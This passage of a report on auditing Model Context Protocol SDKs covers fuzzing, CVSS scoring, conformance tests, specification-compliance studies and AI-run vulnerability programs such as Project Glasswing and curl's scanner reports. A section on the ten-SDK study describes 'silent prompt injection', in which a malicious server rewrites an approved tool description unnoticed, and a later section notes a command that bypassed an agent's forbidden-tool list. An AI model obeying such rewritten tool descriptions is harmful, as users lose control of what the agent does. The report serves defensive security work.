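Fuzzers are much worse at detecting parsing errors than crashes. The Go SDK handled a null character in JSON incorrectly, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Go-Sdk package* (2026). If a parser misreads a message without crashing, the fuzzer reports nothing unless it has the correct result to compare against.

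The same is true of the wrong-client flaw, though a modest change to the test would help. The auditors could give each of two clients its own secret word, have them send overlapping requests to a tool that repeats the word, and stop the test as soon as either client receives the other's word. The fuzzer could then vary the timing and order of the requests. This kind of fuzzing works best after the reviewers have read the session code, because someone has to think of the rule that the test checks.

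### Dependencies and releases

An automated scan can compare an SDK's dependencies with lists of known vulnerabilities in minutes, but it can miss code that the maintainers have copied into the SDK's own package. The TypeScript SDK, for example, includes a prebuilt validator that contains another library, fast-uri. Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that the maintainers updated that library from version 3.1.0 to 3.1.8 on 23 October. Application developers can't update the built-in copy themselves, so auditors have to inspect the finished package as well as its list of dependencies.

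A flaw in an SDK can also affect the packages that depend on it. A package called mcp-handler accepted versions of the TypeScript SDK from before the February fix. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) states that the fault was in the SDK, but mcp-handler did not receive its own advisory until 1 April, eight weeks after the SDK's. During those eight weeks, a scan of an application's direct dependencies would have shown nothing wrong with mcp-handler.

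Reviewers of the release process check who can publish a package and whether it matches the source. The XZ Utils backdoor showed that these checks are necessary. Reviewers should also check that each security fix reaches every version the project still supports. The February flaw returned in 2.x, which suggests that either nobody carried over the fix or the new design undid it.

The October token fix shows how easily copied code falls behind. The SDK has a separate package for older servers, which contains a copy of the 1.x login check. The maintainers added the new audience option to the main packages on 2 October and to that copy on 5 October. A review that covered only the main packages would not have shown that the copy needed the change.

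### Confirming a suspected flaw

Many of the auditors' suspicions at this point will be false alarms, like most of getcommit.dev's. To confirm a flaw, auditors normally write the smallest program that uses the SDK realistically and shows the harm. Cycode did this for the Python login flaw by carrying out the whole exchange in a test and obtaining a working access token.

The test program also shows under what conditions a flaw occurs. For the wrong-client flaw, the auditors would run it with a shared server object and then with a new one for every request. Only the shared object would leak, so developers would know to look for one in their own code. Running the test against older releases shows which versions to list in the advisory. The maintainers can then keep it as a permanent test to catch the flaw if the next rewrite reintroduces it.

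Auditors with a few weeks can't always build an attack to confirm every flaw they suspect. A missing check may be worth reporting even if they haven't found a way to exploit it, as long as they state this in the report. Failing to reproduce a timing problem is weak evidence of safety, because the test may never have produced the timing that triggers it.

### Rating

The auditors then rate each confirmed flaw, usually with CVSS. The score can depend heavily on one judgment. GitLab gives the Python session flaw 7.1 and rates the attack's complexity as high, presumably because the attacker has to learn a session identifier first. If an analyst thought that step was easy and changed only the complexity rating, the score would be 8.3.

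The February wrong-client flaw also scores 7.1, but for different reasons. The analysts who scored it considered the attack easy but expected less damage, because it mostly exposes data rather than altering it. Flaws with the same score can therefore require quite different precautions.

The Python login flaw has two scores, 7.5 for the unattended login methods and 6.5 for the method that requires a person to start the sign-in. Only the higher score meets the project's threshold for the most urgent fixes. The maintainers have to use it because they can't know which method a given application uses, but a developer can use the score for their own application's method.

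Tier 1 SDKs have the shortest deadline for such fixes. According to Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* (2026), the Ruby SDK joined them on 30 October, and the Rust SDK is now in Tier 1 too.

The Kotlin flaw is harder to classify. It looks like an ordinary defect under the MCP project's stdio policy, but it received a CVE in September 2026. An auditor would have recorded it as a reliability problem if they followed the policy, or as a vulnerability if they followed the CVE record.

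### Why upgrading did not fix three of the five

An upgrade fixed the redirect and task flaws. The three others also required developers to change their own code or settings, for different reasons.

For the wrong-client flaw, the new version stops the leak by preventing a server or transport from being shared. A service that still shares one typically fails on its second request, and in some setups the whole process ends. The developer has to create a new server and transport for each request, or one pair for each session. This code change also closes the leak on the old versions. An error is better than a silent leak, but a developer who doesn't expect it may go back to the old version to get the service running again.

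The token fix is an option that is off by default. To use it, the developer has to tell the SDK which audience to expect and change the function that checks tokens to pass on the audience it finds. If the developer does only the first, the server rejects every request. Developers who use the Express package also have to upgrade it, because the older version doesn't pass the option on.

The limit on the number of elements is also off by default. Cornelißen recommends setting it just above the largest input the server's tools need and lowering the maximum request size.

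The maintainers had a good reason to leave the token check off by default, because the SDK can't guess what name a company's login service uses for a particular server, and a wrong guess would lock everyone out. They had less reason to leave off the limit on elements. A generous default would have protected everyone who never reads the release notes. It would have broken a few unusual servers, but their operators could have raised the limit. The SDK already limits the size of requests by default, so there was a precedent.

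The Python login fix has the same weakness. Two login methods stay exposed after the upgrade until the developer specifies which login service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 of the SDK warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Another login method, already deprecated, has no setting for the login service, so its users have to switch to a different method. The Hacker News also advises developers to clear old login registrations once after upgrading, since these aren't tied to any login service.

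An auditor who checks a fix should install the new version, leave every setting as it was, and run the original test again. If the attack still works, the report should list the flaw as partly fixed and state what developers have to do. A scanner that only compares version numbers will mark programs using the new version as safe even if the attack still works on them.

### Who found the flaws

Public sources give little information about how these flaws were found. Neither Cornelißen nor Releasebot names a finder for any of the five October flaws. The release notes credit an account for Anthropic's Claude with the code for all five fixes, but that doesn't show who or what found the flaws. For the February flaw, Snyk's *Race Condition Affecting @modelcontextprotocol/sdk package* (2026) credits Arpeet Kale and one other person but doesn't describe their method.

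Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* gives the best account of how a flaw was discovered. It describes essentially the same login weakness that Cycode later reported in the Python SDK. Belt, a security tester whose real name is Felix Billières, had already found that a malicious server could make the client fetch an address of the server's choosing during login. Belt then went back to the same code to see what the client did with the details it fetched. The OAuth standard requires the client to check that those details name the expected login service, but the code did not.

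Belt reported this to Anthropic by March 2026. Anthropic confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate, because the underlying problem was already in a public issue on the specification. The Python SDK's fix came out on 7 September, about six months later.

Belt found the flaw by starting from an earlier one in the same place and reading the code alongside the standard. Most of the flaws in this section are missing checks on who owns something or who it is meant for. For those, careful reading seems a better use of time than more scanning, though one case isn't enough to establish which method works best.

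## Comparing ten SDKs with one specification

The tester known as Belt found the login weakness by comparing one piece of code with one rule in the OAuth standard. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026), from the University of Minnesota, compares all ten official MCP SDKs with every clause of the specification, using a language model for most of the reading. It uses the June 2025 version of the specification, which two later versions have replaced.

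### From 275 clauses to a list of omissions

The researchers first split the specification into 275 clauses and sorted them by keywords that have a fixed meaning in internet standards. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may ignore for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

| Kind of clause | Number | Share |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| MUST, in all cases | 59 | 21.5% |
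| MUST, under a stated condition | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and similar | 138 | 50.2% |

Yang and colleagues classify 78.5% of the specification as optional, which is everything except the 59 unconditional requirements. This use of "optional" is too broad, because all ten SDKs support both HTTP and stdio, so each has to deal with the rules for HTTP servers, even though those rules are optional for someone who writes only a stdio server.

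Next, the researchers reduced each SDK to a list of the functions it defines and a list of the function calls it makes, with the conditions around each call. Most clauses in the specification have the form "when this happens, do that", which in code becomes a call inside a condition. The lists have the same format for all ten languages, so one analysis works for every SDK.

For each clause, the model chose search terms, looked them up in the lists, read the matching code, and judged whether the SDK implemented the clause, giving a confidence score. If the score was too low, it tried again with new terms, and after a set number of attempts it searched the whole codebase. The 2,750 checks cost $542, or about 20 cents each.

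The researchers then used a model again to assess what an attacker could gain from each missing clause. They counted an omission as a potential risk if it would let an attacker control a message's content or timing, and as an ordinary bug otherwise.

### A tool description that changes without notice

One clause recommends that a server notify its clients when its list of tools changes, if it has declared that it can. The Python SDK had a function for sending this notice, send_tool_list_changed. But add_tool, which adds a tool to the list, never called that function, so no notice went out unless the server's developer sent one manually. The TypeScript SDK sent the notice automatically.

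Yang and colleagues use this difference in an attack like the one Schneider describes, in which a malicious server rewrites a tool's description after the user has approved it. No notice goes out, so neither the application nor the user has any sign of the change. They call this silent prompt injection. They reported it to MCP's security team, which accepted the report and called the declaration "a best practice".

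Changing a description is a real attack, but an automatic notice would do little to stop it, because the malicious server itself would have to send the notice. Its operator can delete the call from the SDK or write the server without the SDK. Automatic notices mainly help honest servers, whose clients might otherwise keep using an old list. Protection against a dishonest server has to run on the client's side, like the Trail of Bits program that blocks changed descriptions.

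Another of the study's examples is more convincing. The specification forbids clients from sending a server any token that the server's own login service did not issue. The Python client checked only that it had a token and that the token had not expired, so it could send a token meant for one server to another. Adding the check protects users because the client is the honest party and the attacker is the server that receives the token. The maintainers gave the report their highest priority label.

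### How accurate are the counts?

The analysis flagged 1,270 omissions. To measure its accuracy, two reviewers and an adjudicator checked 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses in each SDK. The table gives their findings and two figures for recall, the share of real omissions that the analysis caught. The first is the figure Yang and colleagues reported, and the second is corrected for the sizes of the flagged and unflagged groups.

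| SDK | Clauses flagged | False alarms in 20 flagged | Missed omissions in 20 unflagged | Reported recall | Corrected recall |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Go | 80 | 2 | 2 | 90.0% | 79% |
| TypeScript | 82 | 5 | 3 | 83.3% | 68% |
| Python | 93 | 7 | 1 | 92.9% | 87% |
| C# | 98 | 3 | 2 | 89.5% | 82% |
| Java | 106 | 2 | 2 | 90.0% | 85% |
| Rust | 116 | 2 | 1 | 94.7% | 93% |
| Kotlin | 147 | 2 | 3 | 85.7% | 87% |
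| Ruby | 167 | 2 | 2 | 90.0% | 93% |
| Swift | 170 | 0 | 6 | 76.9% | 84% |
| PHP | 202 | 3 | 5 | 77.3% | 90% |

The Python results show why the correction is needed. The reviewers confirmed 13 of the 20 flagged clauses they checked as omissions and found one more among 20 unflagged ones. The reported recall is 13 divided by 14, or 92.9%, which is correct only if the two groups are the same size. The analysis flagged 93 Python clauses and left 182 unflagged. If the same proportions hold across all the clauses, there are about 60 omissions among the flagged clauses and about nine among the unflagged ones, so the analysis caught about 60 of 69, or 87%.

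Across all ten SDKs, the correction lowers recall only from 87% to 86%. It matters more for individual SDKs. TypeScript's recall falls to 68%, and the order of the SDKs changes. Python had more flagged clauses than TypeScript but probably fewer real omissions, about 70 compared with 90.

Even that comparison is uncertain because the samples are small. If one more of the 20 unflagged Python clauses had turned out to be a missed omission, Python's recall would have been 77%. Finding one missed omission in 20 clauses is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%. These figures can show that every SDK left out many clauses, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two SDKs with similar counts.

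The PHP count is also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues give it as 211 in their table and 202 in their text. They found that PHP implemented 73 of the 275 clauses, which leaves 202, so 202 is probably right and the total of 1,270 is about nine too high.

### Are optional clauses to blame?

Yang and colleagues' analysis flagged 47% of the checks on unconditional requirements and 46% of the checks on everything else. Most of the flagged clauses are optional only because most clauses are optional. The results therefore don't support their argument that MCP's many optional clauses cause the omissions by letting SDK developers implement only the core requirements.

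The researchers suggest turning the most important recommendations into requirements. If developers leave out requirements as often as they leave out recommendations, this change may achieve little unless something also checks the code.

### 1,265 potential risks

The step meant to separate dangerous omissions from harmless ones kept 1,265 of the 1,270 flags. It kept all 93 Python flags, although the reviewers' sample suggests that about a third of them were not omissions.

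Its criterion is too broad. Almost every clause of a protocol restricts the content or timing of a message, so almost every omission meets the criterion. One SDK, for example, omitted the recommendation to let developers configure how often a program sends pings, short messages that check whether the other side is still there. An attacker could in theory overload a program with pings. The maintainers accepted the report but gave it their lowest priority, which Model Context Protocol defines as "nice to haves, rare edge cases". The figure of 1,265 is best read as a count of places where an SDK may depart from the specification, without indicating which are dangerous.

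The researchers estimated that each report took them about half an hour to prepare, so they submitted only 26. Maintainers acknowledged 20:

- all three sent through MCP's private security channel;
- 15 of the 20 about the Python SDK, five of them with a high priority;
- one of the two about Go, and the single one about TypeScript.

An acceptance rate of 20 in 26 is good, but it can't be applied to the other 1,200 or so flags. Yang and colleagues describe the 26 reports as a random sample, yet 20 of them concerned the Python SDK, which had only 7% of the flags. A random sample of all the flags would have included about two from that SDK.

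The reports to the SDK projects were public, so the researchers did not explain how an attacker might exploit each omission. Most of the accepted Python reports therefore show only that a maintainer agreed something was missing, not that it was a vulnerability. The maintainers marked the five other Python reports as duplicates of planned work on conformance testing, so those reports did not necessarily fail.

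### Running the code to check

*MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter method to compare two SDKs, Python 1.26.0 and TypeScript 1.29.0, with the November 2025 specification. The specification includes a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields in each message and their permitted values. A program can compare this schema with an SDK's own definitions without a language model. For example, the schema requires costPriority, which states how much cost should matter in choosing a model, to be between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1001.

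For each rule written in prose, a language model still had to read up to 4,000 characters of relevant code and vote three times on whether a check was missing. The researchers then tested the candidates from both methods. They either fed the SDK a forbidden value, or examined the surrounding code and, where they could, ran the forbidden exchange.

Twenty-seven of the 44 candidates from the schema comparison survived, compared with only five of the 39 from the language model. In one rejected case, the model had correctly identified a function that did not check whether the session had started, but another layer of the SDK made that check and refused the request before it reached the function.

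The two studies' survival rates, 13% and 99.6%, measure different things. Sun and colleagues tested whether the gap existed, while the last step of the ten-SDK study rated how serious it was, assuming it existed. The rejected case still points to a risk in both studies, because a model that reads only part of the code can miss a safeguard elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' model could search further when it was unsure, but a model may not be unsure when the code it has read is misleading.

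The confirmed gaps, 13 in Python and 19 in TypeScript with seven in common, are mostly minor. In 19 of the 32, the SDK does not check the format of a web address or similar identifier. A badly formed address does harm only if a program later uses it unsafely.

To see whether such gaps reach finished programs, Sun and colleagues sent malformed addresses to 32 public servers written in TypeScript. All 32 accepted them in two descriptive fields that the two sides exchange when they connect, so the SDK's gaps had spread to every server. Of the 21 servers that handled requests to fetch a resource by its address, most had a check at that point. Fifteen rejected the malformed address, five tried to look it up and found nothing, and one accepted it.

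### The conformance suite

When Yang and colleagues reported their findings, an MCP maintainer asked them for "runnable tests that demonstrate the compliance failure". The project was already building the conformance suite, a collection of such tests.

According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework*, the suite tests a client by starting a test server and having the client connect to it. To test a server, the suite connects to it as a client. It records the messages in both cases and compares them with the specification. Each test situation, such as a tool call or a login, is called a scenario. An SDK's maintainers write a sample server and a sample client that use the SDK's features, and the suite tests those.

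Maintainers can give the suite a list of scenarios they expect to fail. The automated run then reports an error only if another scenario fails or a listed one starts to pass. The second check forces maintainers to keep the list up to date. This is a sensible way to catch new mistakes, but a run can succeed even when the SDK fails every listed scenario.

Both SDKs in the study by Sun and colleagues passed all 42 of the official tests that applied to them. A third-party suite found no failures in its required tests either. Neither suite revealed any of the 32 gaps, mainly because both send well-formed messages and check for the right response. To find a check missing from an SDK, a test has to send a forbidden message. A test client built with an SDK may block that message, so Sun and colleagues wrote theirs without one.

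### New features need tests

A change to the MCP specification starts as a numbered proposal, called a SEP. A rule, SEP-2484, links these proposals to the suite. The project dates the rule to 27 March 2026 and lists it as final.

Under the Model Context Protocol's rule, a proposal that changes behavior visible to the other side of a connection can't become final until someone has added a test scenario for it. A separate file has to list every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, with either the test that covers it or the reason there is none. A failed check on a SHOULD produces only a warning. The scenario has to pass on one working example of the feature, but the guidelines don't require any official SDK to support the feature by then.

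Without the rule, an SDK could lack a major new feature and still score 100% if nobody had written a test for it. But the rule doesn't apply to proposals that were already final, so it requires no tests for any of the 275 clauses in the ten-SDK study.

The rule also does little for security. It exempts recommendations on how to harden an implementation if they don't affect the messages, and it explicitly does not require security tests beyond those each proposal's own requirements call for.

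### What the tiers ask about security

The suite's scores help decide an SDK's tier. *SDKs Tiering System* (SEP-1730; Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposed the three tiers so that developers could see which features an SDK supports and how quickly its maintainers respond. Tier 3 currently has no minimum requirements.

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Connection with security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
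| Conformance tests | 100% passed | 80% passed | Only where a test covers a security rule |
| New protocol features | Before the new version is released | Within six months | Protections added to the protocol arrive sooner |
| First assessment of issues | Two business days | One month | Someone looks at a public report sooner |
| Critical bugs | Fixed in seven days | Fixed in two weeks | Includes vulnerabilities scored 7.0 or higher |
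| Stable release | Required, with clear versioning | At least one | None directly |
| Documentation | Examples for all features | Core features | None directly |
| Dependency policy | Published | Published | May speed up fixes in other libraries |
| Roadmap | Published | Published plan or explanation | None |

None of these requirements calls for a security audit, a threat model, fuzzing or static analysis. Only the deadline for critical bugs mentions vulnerabilities directly, and it applies only after someone has found one.

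That deadline also covers fewer bugs than it did in the original proposal. Harper and Weinberger gave Tier 1 maintainers seven days for "security and critical bugs", with no minimum score. Now a vulnerability has to score at least 7.0, unless it also breaks basic functions. Two of the five flaws published for the TypeScript SDK in October 2026 were rated medium, so this deadline didn't cover them.

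The project measures the time from when a maintainer applies the P0 label, which marks critical issues, to when the issue is closed. A flaw that waits three months for the label and is then fixed in two days therefore counts as a two-day fix. A flaw reported privately may never have a labeled public issue, in which case the measurement would miss it.

The pass rate also needs careful reading because it leaves out tests of experimental features, pending tests, and tests whose correctness someone has disputed. In *Conformance evidence*, a record for a server package outside the official ten, the suite selected 50 server scenarios for the July 2026 version and scored 37, all of which passed. Nine of the 13 unscored scenarios failed. All nine concerned an optional extension that the package had turned off, so it was fair to leave them out, but a reader who saw only "37/37" would not know that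 they existed.

A Tier 1 SDK may move down a tier if any test on its latest stable release keeps failing for four weeks, and a Tier 2 SDK may move down if more than 20% of tests do. The working group that runs the tiers decides each case.

### An "audit" of the PHP SDK

The project confusingly calls its tier assessments audits. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, a page about the PHP SDK, reports that the SDK stayed in Tier 3 after an "official audit" from 19 August 2026.

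The SDK's sample server passed all 67 scored tests, but its client passed only 10 of 50. Almost all the failures involved OAuth, where the client failed 38 of 39 scored login scenarios. The maintainers had already listed those 38 as expected failures. The assessment also found that the SDK had never had a stable release and that its documentation had ten gaps.

This helps a developer find out whether a PHP client can log in to a protected server, but it gives almost no information about whether an attacker could misuse the SDK. An SDK that lacks a login feature can fail dozens of tests without exposing anyone, because there is no login code to exploit. The perfect server score doesn't show that anyone searched the server code for flaws.

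The name probably comes from the project's tool for these assessments, mcp-sdk-tier-audit, which felixweinberger (2026), in *feat*, added to the conformance repository in February. An ordinary program collects test results, response times, labels and releases, and checks for certain files. An AI model then evaluates the documentation against a list of 48 features and reads the policy files. The program notes whether there is a security policy, but this doesn't affect the tier. Neither the program nor the model reviews the SDK's code for vulnerabilities.

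An early version of the tool counted only the scenarios that produced a result, so it left those that crashed out of the total. An SDK that had passed 4 of 23 scenarios could appear to have passed 4 of 4. The developers corrected this before they adopted the tool, but readers should still check which scenarios a pass rate counts.

### What a perfect score can show

Conformance tests have some value for security. Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of MCP who works at Anthropic, wrote in a talk abstract that the suite improves security "by simulating attacks". For example, the July revision requires a client to check which login service issued a code. A test server can pose as the wrong service to check whether the client refuses. Once the test exists, maintainers can run it on all ten SDKs after every change with almost no extra work, which is more often than any team of auditors could check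 them.

This works well for a known attack that breaks a written rule. It might have caught the flaw that sent replies to the wrong client when that flaw returned in version 2 of the TypeScript SDK. But someone would have had to know in advance that the test needed overlapping requests to a shared server object.

The TypeScript SDK was in Tier 1 in July 2026, which requires a perfect score on the test suite. Its releases at the time accepted login tokens meant for other services, but no scored test exposed this flaw. The maintainers disclosed and fixed it only in October.

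*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), an analysis of five agent protocols including MCP, separates breaches of a protocol's specification from weaknesses that don't violate it. It sorts each problem by whether the specification requires the missing protection, recommends it, or doesn't mention it. MCP, for instance, doesn't require a cryptographic signature that ties a tool's description to the party that wrote it. An SDK that accepts a forged description therefore still conforms to the specification, so a conformance test won't detect the weakness.

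The distinction also affects what a researcher should do with a finding. Zheng and Zhang recommend reporting the breach of a requirement as a compliance problem, and proposing a change to the specification where it has no requirement. Sometimes it is hard to tell which applies. They count the MCP SDK's failure to sanitize tool output as a breach, because the specification says that servers must sanitize it. But that rule is addressed to servers, and an SDK's developers can't know what a particular tool is supposed to return. The author of a weather server does know, and can reject a forecast that contains a paragraph of instructions.

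The files that SEP-2484 requires may be the most useful product of the conformance work for auditors. Each file lists the rules that have no test and explains why. Some rules have no test because the suite can't yet express one, and others because they govern behavior inside a program, where a mistake wouldn't show up in any message. Reviewers with a few weeks for an SDK could start with these rules, since the automated tests don't cover them.

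## Audits performed by AI models

Language models did most of the reading in the ten-SDK study, but people designed the comparison and prepared the reports. Since 2025, AI companies and research teams have built systems that do almost all the technical work of an audit.

### From source code to report

The system starts with a copy of the code and an isolated machine to compile and run it on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes tools that map a codebase, pick out likely targets and divide the scan among several agents. Errors can enter at this stage. If the build leaves out an optional module, or a login feature needs an outside service that the machine can't reach, no test will run that code.

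An agent then reads the code and proposes flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a commercial scanner that traces data across files and doesn't rely on known patterns. In an MCP SDK, for example, an agent might suspect that replies can go to the wrong client. It may be wrong because another layer of the SDK prevents this. It may also read the code correctly but misunderstand the trust model, and report behavior that the maintainers intended.

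Next, the agent writes a test that should fail if the flaw is real. This works best for memory errors, because a checking tool can stop the program as soon as one occurs. For a logic error, the agent also has to decide what the program should have done, and if it decides wrongly, the test will confirm its mistake. A test can also prove something trivial. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg complains about models that combine options in sequences no real application is likely to use.

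The system then removes duplicates, since several agents may find the same bug in different ways. It can miss a duplicate and send maintainers the same bug twice, or merge two separate flaws and lose one of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the company's published totals fell in November, mainly because many findings it had already reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

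Finally, the system drafts a patch, reruns the test, and passes everything to a person, who has to catch any mistakes in the patch and judge how serious the flaw is. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the patch suggested for one flaw that Anthropic's scanner reported in curl would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. Models also often overrate severity. Reviewers agreed with the rating for 62% of the 1,752 flaws that Anthropic's model rated high or critical.

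### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defense research agency, ran a competition from 2023 to August 2025 for AI systems that had to find and patch software flaws without human help. The organizers planted the flaws in copies of real open-source projects, so they could count how many the systems missed. Nobody can do this in an ordinary audit, because the total number of flaws is unknown.

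According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. They therefore patched 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those they found, though DARPA mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. These are combined totals, so a single system will usually have missed more.

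DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" is one successful submission, which could be a test, a patch or an assessment of someone else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on language models. That comes to about $6,600 for each planted flaw found, although the money also paid for patches and for several teams to find the same flaws. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years spent building the systems.

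The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time. OSTIF then had Ada Logics check the candidates before anyone contacted the maintainers. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives a total of 27, all of which the engineers could reproduce, though not all were security problems. For example, the document library Apache POI warns developers to expect any type of exception when it processes a file, so an exception caused by a file does not count as a vulnerability there. Some projects had already fixed their bugs, and Google's OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the bugs. Woeste concludes that such systems should compare their findings with a project's documentation before reporting them.

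Several teams have continued to look for flaws since the competition. By March 2026 they had found 83 in more than 30 projects, for which DARPA paid $830,000 in prizes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One team's system, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, has found 25, of which maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more.

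### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, so they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations in June. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the totals. The May figures here come from the Glasswing update and from the dashboard as Openwall (2026) quoted it. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

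| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (high and critical only) | 6,376 |
| Share of reviewed flaws found valid | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The 94.2% validity rate covers only the 17% of candidates that security firms have reviewed. The firms review the most serious-looking candidates first, so the rate may be lower among the rest. "Valid" also includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because they fall outside the project's trust model.

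Human labor limits every later step. The firms have confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reviewed flaws have gone to maintainers. Some of the others are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real bugs it has not yet had the capacity to report. Maintainers then have to write and release the fixes. The serious bugs they fix take two weeks on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

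The patch count will rise as maintainers work through recent reports, and it misses some fixes that projects released without an advisory. It may also credit Anthropic with other people's work. VulnCheck found several entries where the patch seemed to predate the report, and described an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. The company's public ledger partly addresses the second complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full details. Once it releases the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they haven't changed. This shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but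 not that the finding was correct.

Anthropic does not publish a cost per flaw found. In August it committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which makes a cheaper open-source system, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a scan with Claude without realizing it.

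### OpenAI's and Google's programs

OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the model's findings first and help write the patches. *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* reports that Trail of Bits assigned 25 engineers, about a fifth of its workforce, to the opening sprint for five days. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issues in 19 projects in the first week.

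The program's tracker has since grown to 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466, or 23%, and another 213 fixes are awaiting a decision. Trail of Bits labels the other 1,357 "reported + confirmed", but the total includes reports closed during triage, so the share of valid reports is unknown. The 23% rate is almost twice Glasswing's patch rate. Having engineers who write patches probably helps, though the two programs cover different projects and count fixes differently.

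Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google gave credits for its models to the finalists in DARPA's competition. It also has its own patching agent, CodeMender. In October 2025, Google said that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. That figure counts only accepted fixes, so it doesn't show how many proposals were wrong.

### Results for AI infrastructure

None of these programs has published a finding in an official MCP SDK. The closest results are in Patch the Planet, which covers the model-serving software vLLM and the open-source AI agent OpenClaw. OSTIF had offered vLLM a review in 2025.

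In many of the vLLM findings, a request setting makes the server expand a small image or video into an enormous amount of data. This resembles the flaw that let one small message exhaust the memory of a TypeScript MCP server. A high-severity vLLM finding involves pickle, the format that Safetensors was designed to replace. In OpenClaw, the reviewers found a general-purpose command that bypassed an agent's list of forbidden MCP tools. That flaw is in the application, so an audit of the SDKs would not have found it.

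About two-thirds of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard are for memory errors, which are rare in the languages used for the MCP SDKs. But the list also includes a login bypass in the chat program Rocket.Chat and a flaw in the workflow software Temporal that let users alter or delete other groups' work. The Temporal flaw is a failure to check ownership, like several of the SDK flaws that auditors would most want to find. Models can evidently find this kind of flaw, though these records don't show how often they miss it.

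### curl's reports, from invalid to overwhelming

For years, the curl project paid rewards for reports of valid vulnerabilities. During 2025, people seeking these rewards submitted a growing number of AI-generated reports of vulnerabilities that did not exist. Fewer than one in 20 submissions turned out to be real, and the maintainers had to read each false report closely enough to reject it. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

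The invalid reports have since almost disappeared. The best score on CyberGym, a test of whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Stenberg dates the change in reports at curl to spring 2026 and describes the new problem as "high volume, high quality". The project has received hundreds of reports in recent months, all written with some help from AI.

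This is harder on the maintainers, because they can't dismiss a correct report. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg says the team felt immediate relief, and he knows of no harm from the pause. Since 26 October, people who find flaws of low or medium severity have had to report them in public, so that others can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read those reports before a fix is out. The project accepts this risk only for these less severe flaws, which made up over 90% of its submissions in recent years.

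In late October curl also joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends a model's findings to maintainers without human review. The first email, on 5 November, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the remaining one was the report with the backward patch.

So 91% of these reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure, but the maintainers would care more about the second. curl is not a typical case. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) counts two to three hundred bug fixes that other AI tools had already prompted in under a year. The project has also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. A less thoroughly checked project would probably get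 more serious findings and have fewer people to deal with them.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that the service solves Anthropic's problem by shifting the sorting of reports to maintainers. This is accurate, but maintainers choose whether to join. Anthropic writes in its own *OSS Scanner* that the service suits projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. An MCP SDK would probably meet the main entry criteria, since it handles untrusted input and a great many programs depend on it. Receiving 45 reports, as curl did, would burden SDK maintainers who are already behind.

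### What maintainers want from a report

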